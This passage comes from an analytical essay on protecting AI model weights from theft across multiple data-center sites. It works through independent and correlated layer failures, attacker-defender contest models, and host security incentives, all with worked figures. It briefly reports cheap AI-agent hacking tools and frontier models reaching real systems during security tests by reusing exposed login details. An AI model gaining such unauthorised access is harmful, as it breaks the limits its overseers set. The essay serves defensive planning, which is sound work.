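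Size is a harder problem. The protected area has to include every chip that works on the model, since one unprotected machine would defeat the protection. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* says that its protected machines with NVIDIA chips can't form clusters, and that customers can't attach Google's own AI chips to protected machines. It lists two types of protected GPU machine, each with one GPU, which is far too few for a two-terabyte model. NVIDIA's *supported platforms* describes how all the GPUs in one server can share a protected area. NVIDIA's newest system, Vera Rubin, extends protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and encrypts the connections between them. NVIDIA named Microsoft's Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud companies adopting its confidential computing, but not Amazon or Google.

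Other parts are at an earlier stage. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a standard by the company OPAQUE for stating which hardware may run a given set of weights. The standard's public demonstration used made-up attestations and no real chips.

According to *CloakLM*, a protected GPU controls who may read its memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would be too slow. Someone who can physically probe the hardware might therefore recover them.

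The *secure weight module* is a proposal to close that gap. It would be a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself, with no operating system and only a few permitted commands. If it detected tampering, it would erase its secrets. *AI Security Priorities* ranks it eighth in importance and says it is probably several years from everyday use. Leading firms estimate that making such hardware resist the most capable governments would take between 18 months and four years. It should also slow the model by less than about 10%. Even a perfect module would not fully protect the model's abilities, because a thief could still learn a good deal from the model's answers.

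At sites with suitable machines, a developer deciding in December 2026 could reasonably count protected inference as an extra layer of security against most outsiders and ordinary staff. Setting b at 10% for a foreign intelligence service would be a guess.

### Splitting the weights between sites

The developer could also make best shot apply between sites by giving each site only part of the weights. A model passes each request through a long series of calculations. Site 1 could hold the weights for the first half of the series and send its intermediate results to site 2, which would hold the rest. A thief would have to rob both sites to get the whole model. If each site had an independent 1% risk of theft, the chance of losing the whole model would be 0.01%.

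Six sites could form three such pairs. Because all the first halves are identical, as are all the second halves, a thief could combine the first half from site 1 with the second half from site 4. The risk is therefore (1 − 0.99^3)^2, or 0.09%. That is three times the sum of the three pairs' separate risks, 0.03%, but far below the 5.85% for six complete copies.

Splitting the model between two sites slows it down. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token site 1 has to send its intermediate results to site 2 and wait for the reply before starting on the next. If a round trip between distant cities takes 60 milliseconds, this adds a minute to an answer of 1,000 tokens. Between two buildings in the same city, with a round trip of one millisecond, it adds a second. The split also makes it much harder to limit outgoing data, because the intermediate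 results are large. If they consist of 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, site 1 has to send out 20,000 bytes for a token that takes up about four bytes as text. Both sites must also be working, so the developer loses some of the reliability it wanted from having more sites.

*CloakLM* describes how developers already spread large models over many machines, with parts of the model moving between racks. They do this inside one cluster, where the same guards protect every part, so splitting the model this way adds no layer of security. Half a model may also be worth stealing, since a thief might be able to train a replacement for the missing half for less than the cost of training the whole model.

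Splitting works better for backups, because nobody has to run them. The developer can encrypt a backup and divide the key between two people at different sites, so that neither can open it alone.

### When the layers fail together

These small numbers come from multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, which is correct only if the layers fail independently. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, according to the US Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but because of a software flaw it worked for business and government accounts too.

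Suppose the example fleet has a common system of this sort, such as the one that decides who may log in everywhere, and that it has a yearly chance c of opening every layer at every site. The weights are safe only if the common system holds and no site fails on its own:

R = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)^n

With c at 0.5%, the risk for five sites is 5.38%, compared with 4.90% without the common system. Adding a sixth site at 1% raises the risk to 6.32%, an increase of about 0.95 points. The increase is almost the same without the common system, because the first five sites were already exposed to that system's risk.

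If all the risk came from the system the sites share, a breach of that system would expose every copy of the weights, and a new site would add no risk. A developer could then truthfully report that expansion had no effect on the risk, even if the risk was high.

Layers can't reduce c, because the common system opens all of them. This table shows how much the assumption of independence overstates the safety of the five sites:

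| Layers at each site | Risk if all layers are independent | Risk with a 0.5% common system | Added by a sixth site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.90% | 5.38% | 0.95 points |
| 3 | 0.50% | 1.00% | 0.10 points |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.55% | 0.01 points |
| 5 | 0.005% | 0.50% | 0.001 points |

A developer who ignores the common system underestimates the risk by about a tenth with two layers, and by a factor of a hundred with five. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider to make the same point about safety equipment. When the separate barriers are good, even a small common cause can account for most of the remaining risk.

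Layers' failures can be related even when the layers have no obvious system in common. Lohn's 2019 paper handles this with a dependence factor f, which changes a site's risk from p^n to f^(n−1) × p^n. If f is 2, a layer that would otherwise fail 10% of the time fails 20% of the time once the previous layer has failed. Two layers then give a 2% risk and a third cuts it to 0.4%, so an extra layer offsets having five times as many sites, instead of ten. The factor can also be below 1, for example if forcing a door makes enough noise to alert the guards.

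Dependence between layers also affects which ones the developer should buy. In Lohn's simplest pricing, a layer's cost is inversely proportional to its chance of failing, so two layers that each have a 10% chance of failing cost the same as seven that each have a 35% chance. If the layers are independent, the seven weaker ones are far better, with a combined risk of 0.06% against 1%. If f is 2, they are worse, at 4.1% against 2%. Many cheap products from one supplier, running on one administrator's account, may well be this dependent.

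Using different suppliers helps less than it seems to. Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to similar training, which leads people to make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. It also reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial shared failures. This matters for a developer that relies on a second person to approve software updates. If an AI agent fills that role and was trained on much the same data as the agent that wrote the update, its approval gives less assurance than it appears to. *AI Security Priorities* raises the same concern.

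*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that rely on different technologies, signals or power sources. For the example fleet, where the developer puts a third layer matters as much as how good the layer is. Suppose the layer fails 10% of the time. If the common system controls it, the fleet's risk is 1.00%. If each site runs its own layer independently of the common system, a thief who breaks that system still has to beat one of the five layers, and the risk is 0.70%. If a single barrier, also independent of the common system, protects all the copies, the thief has only one chance to beat it, and the risk is 0.54%.

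A key service for protected inference could be that single barrier, but only if the accounts that run it are separate from the ones that run everything else. It can also become the common system. If the developer relaxes the other layers because the chips are protected, a failure at the chip maker, the key service or the team that builds the program can expose every copy of the weights. For example, Cohere uses an Intel service to check attestations, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, so a fault in that service would affect every machine that relies on it.

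A new site can also make the common system more dangerous. Suppose the five sites have three layers each, and the sixth brings in new administrators who raise c from 0.5% to 0.6%. The fleet's risk then rises from 1.00% to 1.20%. Half of the increase comes from the site's own defenses and half from its connection to the common system, and an inspection of the building wouldn't reveal the second half.

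The lack of known thefts is even weaker evidence about c than about the individual sites. If 100 site-years without a theft come from fleets of five sites, they amount to only 20 fleet-years. With a 0.5% yearly chance of a shared failure, the chance of having none in 20 fleet-years would be about 90%. Even with a 5% yearly chance, it would be more than a third.

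## Allowing for attackers who choose where to strike

The estimates so far have used a fixed yearly chance of losing the weights at each site, 1% or 3%, regardless of what happened at the other sites. But thieves and developers react to each other. If the developer doubles the guards at site 1, a thief may turn to site 2, as card criminals turned to foreign cash machines once British shops began checking PINs. When a sixth site opens, a thief who had given up on the first five may reconsider an attack, and the developer may move guards from the old sites to the new one.

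The 1% is partly a result of such choices. A site can have a good record because its defenses are strong or because attackers chose an easier site. In the second case, its risk will rise when the developer fixes the easier site, even though the site itself hasn't changed.

Economists call this kind of situation a *contest*. Konrad explains in *Strategy in contests* that participants spend effort to win something, and their efforts determine who gets it. Lawsuits, promotions at work, wars and sports are all examples. In the contests that follow, neither side gets back what it has spent, whether it wins or loses.

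Suppose one thief and one developer each decide how much to spend at every site. Winning at least one site is worth vA to the thief (A for attacker), and holding every site is worth vD to the developer. They choose at the same time, without seeing each other's spending. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own spending.

### Lottery and auction

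Economists have two standard rules for who wins a site. Let a be what the thief spends there and d what the developer spends. In the *lottery*, the thief's chance of winning is the thief's share of the total,

a / (a + d)

as if the two sides had bought raffle tickets. In the *auction*, whoever spends more wins for certain, and the developer wins a tie. If the thief spends 10 and the developer 30, the thief wins 25% of the time in the lottery and never in the auction. If the thief spends 31, the chance is 51% in the lottery and 100% in the auction.

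Both rules are special cases of one formula for the thief's chance of winning, a^r / (a^r + d^r), as Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta explain in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (2018). Setting r = 1 gives the lottery, and the formula approaches the auction as r grows without limit. A thief who outspends the developer two to one wins 67% of the time at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and 97% at r = 5. In a contest over a single target, every r above 2 gives both sides the same average winnings as the auction, so the auction is a reasonable guide even where luck plays some part.

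The lottery model suits attacks that depend on chance, such as whether an employee opens a booby-trapped email, while the auction model suits attacks that depend on preparation. RAND's security levels are closer to the auction model, since each level describes the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop, and a stronger attacker is expected to get through.

### In the lottery, the thief attacks every site

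In a lottery, the first few dollars a thief spends at a site raise the chance of success the most. Suppose the developer spends $10 at each of five sites and the thief has $10. A thief who spends it all at one site has a 50% chance of success. A thief who spends $2 at each site has about a 60% chance, because the chance that all five sites hold is (10/12)^5, or about 40%.

The economists Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied this version. In equilibrium the thief attacks every site with the same force, and the developer defends them all equally. The developer's chance of holding all n sites is

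(vD / (vD + vA))^n

as long as vD is at least (n − 1) × vA. Kovenock and colleagues later proved that there is no other equilibrium. If keeping the weights is worth 50 times as much to the developer as stealing them is to the thief, the chance of theft is 9.4% with five sites and 11.2% with six.

The formula has the same form as the weakest-link one for thieves who try every site, 1 − (1 − p)^n. But p now follows from what each side has at stake, p = vA / (vA + vD), so nobody has to guess it. If the developer had 99 times as much at stake as the thief, p would be 1%, and the risks would be the same 4.90% and 5.85% as before. So the earlier calculation still holds in the lottery, even though both sides respond to the new site.

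They respond mainly by spending more in total. At a ratio of 50, the developer's spending rises from 4.4 times vA with five sites to 5.2 times vA with six. The developer and the thief both spend about 2% less at each site, so p doesn't change.

When vD is less than (n − 1) × vA, defending the fleet every time is no longer worthwhile. The developer then sometimes spends nothing at any site, choosing at random so that the thief can't tell when. If vD is 50 times vA, this starts at 52 sites. If vD is 4 times vA, it starts at six sites. The developer then leaves all six undefended a fifth of the time, and the chance of theft is 73%, up from 67% with five sites. Clark and Konrad found that a defender with many fronts gains nothing on average, even with an advantage on each of them.

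No real developer would decide at random each year whether to hire guards, so it is more useful to read the result as showing that, beyond some point, resisting a particular thief costs more than it is worth. A developer beyond that point might stop trying to defend against the strongest attackers and plan only for the rest.

### In the auction, the thief attacks one site at random

A developer that always spent 10 at each site would lose every auction, because the thief could spend 11 at one of them. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable. *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2017) gives the solution, and also allows a site to have several layers. In that solution, the thief attacks at most one site at a time, and sometimes none.

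In the equilibrium they describe, the developer picks a random amount and spends the same at every one-layer site. If the thief spends 20 at site 1 and 15 at site 2, the second attack is wasted, because whenever 15 is enough at site 2, 20 is enough at site 1. Attacking several sites can be worthwhile only if they are likely to have different levels of defense on the same day. This is one reason to keep sites alike, although a shared fault would then expose all of them.

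At a site with L layers, the thief has to win every layer, so they must spend something on each. The developer needs to hold only one layer, which it picks at random. This makes the site less attractive, and the thief attacks it 1/L times as often as a site with one layer. The fleet's *exposure* is the sum of 1/L across its sites. Five one-layer sites have an exposure of 5. The five sites of the example fleet have two layers each, so their exposure is 2.5.

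Kovenock and Roberson give each side's strategy and average winnings but not the chance of theft, which can be worked out from their Theorem 1. While vD is at least exposure × vA:

1. The thief attacks with probability exposure × vA / vD, and otherwise stays at home.
2. The thief's spending in an attack is equally likely to fall anywhere in a certain range, and so is the developer's. Since the two amounts are independent, the thief's is higher half the time.

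Multiplying these gives

chance of theft = exposure × vA / (2 × vD)

When vD is below exposure × vA, the thief always attacks, and the developer sometimes leaves the whole fleet undefended. The developer defends it with probability vD / (exposure × vA). The thief wins half the time when the fleet is defended and every time when it isn't, so the chance of theft is 1 − vD / (2 × exposure × vA).

These formulas agree with Kovenock and colleagues' published predictions for four one-layer targets. With a prize of 200 for the defender and 40 for the attacker, the first formula gives 4 × 40/400, or 40%. If the attacker's prize is 80 instead, the second formula gives 1 − 200/640, or 69%.

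When vD is 50 times vA and each site has one layer, the thief attacks each site 2% of the time and succeeds in half of the attacks, so the total chance of theft across five sites is 5%. A sixth site adds one percentage point, or half a point if it has two layers. If all the sites have two layers, as in the example fleet, the chance of theft is 2.5% with five sites and 3% with six.

The second layer helps less here than in the best-shot calculation, where a layer that failed 10% of the time cut a site's risk tenfold. Luck plays no part in the auction, so extra layers only increase the resources an attack requires, and the developer takes part of the benefit by spending less on guards. A two-layer site is attacked less often than a one-layer site, but the attacks that do happen succeed just as often.

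Because the thief can stay away for long periods, a record without attacks also doesn't show that no capable thief wants the weights. In this example, the thief attacks the five one-layer sites in only 10% of years, if each contest lasts a year. The chance of a decade with no attack is 35%, even though a capable thief wants the weights throughout. Kovenock and colleagues similarly argue that waves of terrorist attacks may be rare because of how attackers and defenders respond to each other, and not only because terrorists lack resources.

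### A weaker site in the auction

Neither contest model easily represents the 3% site. In both, a dollar buys the same protection everywhere and the developer can always spend more where it needs to. A host that has never guarded anything as valuable as model weights might need to spend three dollars for the protection other hosts get for one.

The reasoning behind Kovenock and Roberson's theorem extends to this case. For the developer to have no reason to change its spending, each extra dollar must prevent the same loss at every site. The thief must therefore attack the expensive site three times as often as the others. That site counts 3 toward exposure instead of 1, and at a ratio of 50 it adds 3 percentage points to the chance of theft, close to the 2.85 that the independent calculation gave for the 3% site.

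The theorem also gives the total cost of a new site to the developer. Suppose the weights are worth $100 million to the thief, and keeping them is worth $5 billion to the developer. A new one-layer site then needs $50 million of security on average, and adds a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, which is another $50 million. The total is $100 million, the same as the value of the weights to the thief. For a two-layer site it is $50 million. (All these figures are invented.)

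### If the thief can see the defenses

In both models the thief has to choose without knowing how well each site is defended that day. Kovenock and Roberson justify this by pointing out that defenders can hide their resources or move them at random too fast for an attacker to follow. A developer can do this with patrols and log checks, but not with a wall or a chip that takes a year to replace.

If the thief can see everything, unpredictability no longer helps, and the developer has to spend the full vA at every site so that no attack is worth its cost. In the example, the developer spends $100 million a site and there are no thefts. The total is the same as before, but all of it goes on security.

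Layers lose their value when a thief can see how much the developer has spent on each one. The thief then cares only about the total cost of beating them all, so $100 million split over two layers deters no better than $100 million spent on one. When the spending is hidden, a second layer helps because the thief doesn't know which layer the developer has strengthened. This is a reason to keep secret which controls are strongest at which site.

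Trying to fix a weak site can also reveal it. Kovenock and Roberson describe Powell's study of a defender that knows which of its targets are vulnerable when the attacker doesn't. Protecting the weakest target makes sense, but the attacker can then infer which one it is.

### What the two values stand for

The ratio of vD to vA affects the answer much more than the choice between lottery and auction does. The table gives the chance of theft for sites with one layer each:

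| vD / vA | Auction, five sites | Auction, six sites | Lottery, five sites | Lottery, six sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 6% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| 10 | 25% | 30% | 37.9% | 43.6% |
| 6 | 41.7% | 50% | 53.7% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 60% | 66.7% | 67.2% | 73.2% |
| 1 | 90% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 93.3% |

In both models, the sixth site adds the most risk when the ratio is near the number of sites. In the auction, it raises the chance of theft by 8.3 percentage points at a ratio of 6, but by only 1.7 at a ratio of 1, where the thief would probably have got the weights anyway.

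For a state, vA might start with the cost of training a similar model. The state would also save time, and it might want the model for military or intelligence work whose value is hard to put in dollars. Kovenock and Roberson note that a player who pays less for the same force behaves exactly like one with a more valuable prize. A state that already employs skilled hackers, and protects them from arrest, therefore has a higher effective vA than a criminal gang that values the weights equally.

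vD is what the developer would lose in a theft. This is less than the value of the model, because the developer would still have its own copy. It would lose some of its lead over competitors and perhaps some customers, and it might face lawsuits. The harm that a thief could do to other people with the model is part of vD only if the developer cares about it or a court makes the developer pay for it. The public would therefore probably want the developer to behave as if vD were higher.

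Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion, and the weights are worth $500 million to a state. The ratio of these values is 10, so in the auction the chance of theft is 25% with five sites and 30% with six. If the state also pays half as much as the developer for the same force, the ratio falls to 5 and the chances rise to 50% and 58%. Nobody knows the real figures to within a factor of two, so these models are better for showing which factors matter than for producing a number for a risk report.

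These models also assume only one thief. Several states might each want a copy of the weights, and the developer would have to defend against all of them at once, though the same guards would work against each.

### An experiment with students

Kovenock and colleagues tested both models on 96 students at Purdue University. In each round, one student attacked four boxes and another defended them. Both put tokens on the boxes and lost those tokens whether they won or not. The defender won 200 tokens for holding all four boxes, and the attacker won either 40 or 80 for taking at least one. Half the sessions used the lottery rule and half the auction rule. Each student played 20 rounds with each prize against changing opponents, half as attacker and half as defender. Students earned $25 on average.

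| Rule | Attacker's prize | Attackers' predicted win rate | Measured win rate | Attacked at most one box | Attacked all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 24% |
| Lottery | 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 32% |
| Auction | 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 6% |
| Auction | 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 12% |

In the auction, the students behaved much as the theory predicted. Most attackers chose one box or none. Defenders facing the larger prize covered all four boxes 62% of the time, against a prediction of 62.5%, and gave up 30% of the time, putting nothing on any box.

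In the lottery, every attacker should have attacked all four boxes, but more than half attacked at most one. The economists suggest that people find it natural to concentrate on one target when they need only one.

It is unclear how much this reduced the students' winnings. Among attackers who hadn't wildly overspent, those who chose one box won an average of 3.8 tokens a round with the smaller prize, and those who attacked all four won 6.7. Including the overspenders, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1, and with the larger prize the one-box attackers did slightly better. A mistake that reduces winnings so little could easily persist.

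The measured win rates in the lottery are close to the predictions partly because attackers spent more than predicted. With the smaller prize, they put an average of 4.4 tokens on each box instead of the predicted 3.2, and their winnings averaged 2.7 tokens instead of the predicted 7.8. Overspending is common in experiments of this kind.

The experiment supports the idea that stakes matter. Doubling the attacker's prize raised the win rate from 33% to 68% in the auction and from 51% to 68% in the lottery. But there were always four boxes, so it doesn't show the effect of adding a fifth. The students also had a few dollars at stake and little time, whereas an intelligence agency can hire somebody to do the calculation.

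If real thieves concentrate on one site even where luck matters, the lottery figures overstate the risk of a new site. A single attack has the same chance of success whether the developer has five sites or six, as long as it keeps up its spending at each one.

### When AI makes attempts cheap

Concentrating on one target makes most sense when each attack takes a lot of work, and AI agents are reducing that work. *Mako* (2026) describes an AI system that breaks into web applications. A run against 104 test targets cost $479, or about $4.61 for each one it solved. These were exercises, not guarded data centers, so getting past a developer's outer defenses surely costs more, but the run shows that an attempt now costs little.

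According to *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a worm that writes its own attack for each machine combines the reach of a mass attack with tailoring that used to require experts, which could make targeted attacks cheaper and lead to attacks on more targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attempts on a massive scale can be profitable even if few succeed.

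At the start of November 2026, experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The weaknesses these attackers exploited were not new. The NCSC also warned that AI was cutting attackers' costs, largely because hacking software that they can combine with cheap AI models is now widely available, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

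In the contest models, cheaper attacks have the same effect as a bigger prize. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly describes AI making attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. If AI cuts the thief's costs to a tenth and does nothing for the developer, a ratio of 50 becomes 5. In the auction, the chance of theft from five one-layer sites then rises from 5% to 50%, and a sixth site raises it to 58%. If AI also cuts the developer's costs to a tenth, the ratio stays at 50 and the chance of theft doesn't change.

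The thief's costs therefore matter only relative to the developer's. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). But AI is also helping software makers find and fix flaws faster, and the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. If the thief's costs fell to a tenth and the developer's to a fifth, the ratio would be 25, and the chance of theft would be 10% with five sites and 12% with six.

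These calculations overstate the saving by applying it to everything a thief does. AI doesn't make it ten times cheaper to bribe a technician or carry a disk past a guard.

Cheaper attempts might also change which model fits, though not automatically, since in the auction the thief attacks at most one site however cheap the attack is. But a thousand varied attempts, each with a small chance of success, are more like raffle tickets than like one carefully prepared operation. An AI agent can also calculate that spreading its attempts is better, which most of the students didn't do. I therefore expect thieves who use agents to come closer to the lottery's full coverage, attacking many sites at once. At a ratio of 50, a sixth site would then add 1.8 points instead of 1.

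This may not happen fully. An attack on one site may alert the staff at the others, which neither model includes. A thief who depends on surprise might still choose a single site even if attempts were free, especially if the developer's sites share alarms. Lohn also showed that if layers fail independently, adding a few more can offset a very large number of extra attempts.

Attempts that take little effort probably matter most for copies that the developer has lost track of. Both models assume that the developer knows about every site and can choose to defend it. An old copy in a storage account behind one password has no other defense. A human team might never think to look there, but agents can check many accounts. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed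 login details.

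## When different companies run the sites: who will pay for security

In the contests, one defender decided what to spend at every site. When a developer rents its sites, each host decides how many guards to hire and how quickly to install patches, and pays for them itself, though the developer would probably lose far more from a theft than the host would. Economists first built the three models for this kind of problem, in which each party is tempted to let the others pay.

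### Two hosts with different amounts at stake

Alder and Birch are two invented hosts that serve the same model. A theft of the weights would cost Alder $500 million in lost business and Birch, which is smaller, $100 million. Each unit of security effort costs Alder $5 million a year and Birch $3 million. Effort lowers the chance of theft as in the budget calculation, where risk = e^(−effort).

In Varian's model, a party that has to rely on itself adds effort until the next unit would cost more than it saves. On this curve, that happens when the risk has fallen to c/v, the cost of a unit divided by what the party would lose. Alder stops at 5/500, or 1%, which takes 4.6 units. Birch stops at 3/100, or 3%, which takes 3.5 units. The sixth site in the example fleet could be weaker for this reason alone, even if its operator is competent. Varian ranks the parties by v/c, their benefit-cost ratio,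 which is 100 for Alder and 33 for Birch.

Under total effort, Alder provides all the security, because its 4.6 units exceed the 3.5 that Birch wants in total. If Birch contributed 2 units, Alder would cut its own effort to 2.6, so Birch's spending would not make the weights any safer. Alder spends $23 million a year, and the chance of theft is 1%. If the two hosts acted in their joint interest, Birch would provide all the security because its effort is cheaper. They would spend $15.9 million on 5.3 units, and the risk would be 0.5%. The developer is likely to pay for a fleet's shared tools in the same way, because it has the most to lose and the hosts can rely on it.

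Under weakest link, neither host gains by doing more than the other. If both do one unit, the chance of theft is 37%, and neither can lower it alone, so both stay there. The same holds for every common level from 0 to 3.5 units, so each is a Nash equilibrium. Of these, 3.5 units is best for both hosts, with a 3% risk, and Varian considers it the natural one to expect. Birch sets that level because it has the lower ratio. Alder would pay for 4.6 units if Birch did too, but any spending beyond Birch's level is wasted. The hosts' combined payoff would be highest at 4.3 units each, with a 1.3% risk. That is more risk than they would accept under total effort, because both now have to do the work.

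In the best-shot model, one equilibrium here has the party with the highest ratio doing everything, as in total effort. Varian treats the two models as equivalent, but best shot also has an equilibrium in which Birch does 3.5 units and Alder does none, leaving a 3% risk instead of 1%. To cut the risk to 1%, Alder would have to pay for all 4.6 units itself, spending $23 million to save an average of $10 million a year, so it does nothing.

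Grossklags and colleagues found that, in the best-shot model, identical parties who choose simultaneously would never reach a stable outcome, because everyone stops protecting once somebody protects and everyone starts again when nobody does. They suggest side payments as a remedy, at least in small groups. A developer could pay one host to provide the protection.

The weakest-link results above assume that a thief makes one attempt, at the least secure site. When thieves try every site independently, the hosts have much less reason to match each other. If Birch's site has a 3% risk, Alder's best response is a 1.03% risk at its own site, and even if Birch's risk were 50%, Alder would let its own rise only to 2%. Each host still ignores the harm a theft would do to everybody else.

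### The order in which hosts commit

Hosts rarely sign their contracts on the same day, and a host that commits early can change what later hosts do. Under total effort, if Birch commits first, it offers nothing, knowing that Alder will then do 4.6 units. If Alder commits first, it too can offer nothing, because Birch will then do 3.5 units to protect itself. This leaves Alder about $13 million a year better off than doing the work itself. The risk is therefore 1% if Birch goes first and 3% if Alder does. Varian advises having the party with the lower ratio go first, though under total effort, sequential commitments never give more reliability than simultaneous ones.

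In the weakest-link model, it helps if the hosts choose their spending in turn. The first host knows that the second will match its spending, up to the second host's own limit, so it need not fear being the only one to spend. The only equilibrium is then the best one, at 3.5 units. A developer might therefore let hosts see each other's commitments to secure their own sites, but be more careful about letting a powerful host opt out of shared work early.

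People only partly follow the total-effort reasoning. In an experiment with pairs of people, reported in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, the total was lower when partners took turns than when they contributed at the same time, as predicted. But some people who went second punished a stingy partner by contributing less than was in their own interest. First movers responded by contributing more, and the predicted advantage of going first didn't appear. According to *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, the simple theory that players are selfish also fails in laboratory versions of the best-shot game.

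### Does it matter how many hosts there are?

Varian finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as the number of parties grows, but also that the number makes no difference when the parties are identical. These two results seem to contradict each other.

Both follow from the same rule, that the party with the worst ratio sets the level. If every host would stop at a 1% risk, the worst of twenty hosts is no worse than the worst of five. If hosts differ, a larger group is likelier to include a very bad one. Let each host's stopping point fall anywhere between 0 and 2% with equal likelihood, and the average results are:

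| Hosts | Identical hosts | Different hosts, weakest link | Different hosts, total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 1.67% | 0.33% |
| 6 | 1% | 1.71% | 0.29% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.90% | 0.10% |

The weakest-link column is the same as in the earlier calculation for a developer that doesn't know which site is worst, because both depend on the highest of several random numbers. Total effort improves with more hosts because the best host does the work, and a larger group is more likely to include a very good one.

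A new host therefore affects the weakest-link level only if its ratio is lower than that of every existing host. A developer considering a third host after Alder and Birch would want to know whether the new host cares less about theft, relative to its costs, than Birch does, but would not need to compare it with Alder.

If thieves try every site, adding an identical one still raises the fleet's risk. The result for identical hosts is only about how much effort they make. They can also settle on too little effort. Under total effort, five identical hosts would stop adding effort at a 1% risk, when the best level for the five together is 0.2%. Under weakest link, the best equilibrium for identical hosts is also the best level for the group, but the group in the model includes only the hosts, not the developer, which has the most to lose.

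### Protecting the weights or protecting the company

Making somebody else bear the loss from a theft is cheaper for a host than preventing it. Grossklags and colleagues added this kind of choice to the three models and called it self-insurance. Their standard example is keeping backups, which don't stop an attack but reduce the loss it causes. Backups can't limit the damage from stolen weights, but a host can buy a policy or negotiate a clause that caps what it owes the developer.

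Each of N parties chooses a level of protection e and a level of insurance s, both between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

Here M is what the company starts with, p is the chance of an attack, L is the loss, b is the cost of full protection and c is the cost of full insurance. H is the group's joint protection, which is the average of the e's under total effort and the smallest e under weakest link. A made-up host has a p of 10% and an L of $100 million, so its expected yearly loss with no defenses, pL, is $10 million. Full protection costs $1.5 million and full insurance costs $4 million.

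Under total effort, one host's protection raises the average by only 1/N, so it saves that host pL/N. Protecting is worthwhile only if this exceeds b, or

pL > bN

With six hosts, bN is $9 million and the condition holds. With seven, bN is $10.5 million and the condition fails, so each host would rather stop protecting, whatever the others do. All seven then buy insurance for $4 million each, although full protection would have cost $1.5 million each.

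Even a smaller group may fail to protect itself. With five hosts at these prices, there is one equilibrium in which everybody protects and another in which everybody insures. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) proves where the tipping point between them lies. A host protects only if the efforts of the other four add up to more than 2.75, so it has to expect at least three of them to protect fully.

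The same paper also models hosts that differ. With two hosts, if insurance costs one of them $7 million instead of $4 million, that host will protect no matter what the other does. The other then finds protection worthwhile too, although its own insurance is still cheap. A developer could therefore get both to protect by refusing to cap one host's liability. With five hosts, it would have to make insurance expensive for three of them before the remaining two followed. The first would protect regardless of the others if its insurance cost more than $9.5 million. The second would then follow if its insurance cost more than $7.5 million, and the third if its insurance cost more than $5.5 million.

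### A small doubt in a large group

In the weakest-link model, the conditions for equilibrium depend on the lowest level of protection in the group, regardless of the number of hosts. At the prices given earlier, the hosts are better off protecting than insuring as long as that level stays above about 71%. If it falls lower, they all switch to insurance.

But each host has to believe that none of the others will slack. If each has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

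1 − (1 − 0.02)^N

If each host independently has a 2% chance of failing to protect its site, the chance that at least one fails to is 9.6% for five hosts and 33% for twenty. Grossklags and colleagues conclude that the slightest rumor of one defection could make everybody give up on protection. At these prices, hosts would need a somewhat stronger reason to give up. A host that protects pays $1.5 million and still faces the $10 million expected loss if another host doesn't protect, so it should switch to insurance only when the chance that at least one other host doesn't exceeds 25%. If each of the others has a 2% chance of not protecting, the total passes 25% when the sixteenth host joins. If each has a 10% chance, it passes 25% when the fourth joins.

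Hosts may slack on security because they consider only attacks aimed at themselves. Grossklags and Johnson model a group of N users, one expert and the rest naive. Naive users protect themselves only if their own chance of attack, multiplied by their loss L, is at least the cost of protection b. If those chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, all the naive users protect themselves with probability (1 − b/L)^(N−1). With b at 1.5% of L, that is 94% for a group of five and 75% for a group of twenty. An even spread assumes that some hosts are attacked very often. If the chances clustered near zero, many more naive hosts would be unprotected.

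### What groups do in the laboratory

The best-known test of such groups is an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents.

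After each round, the students normally learned only the lowest effort. The same people played several versions of the game:

| Version | Group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effort costs 10 cents a unit | 14 to 16 people | 72% were at effort 1 within ten rounds |
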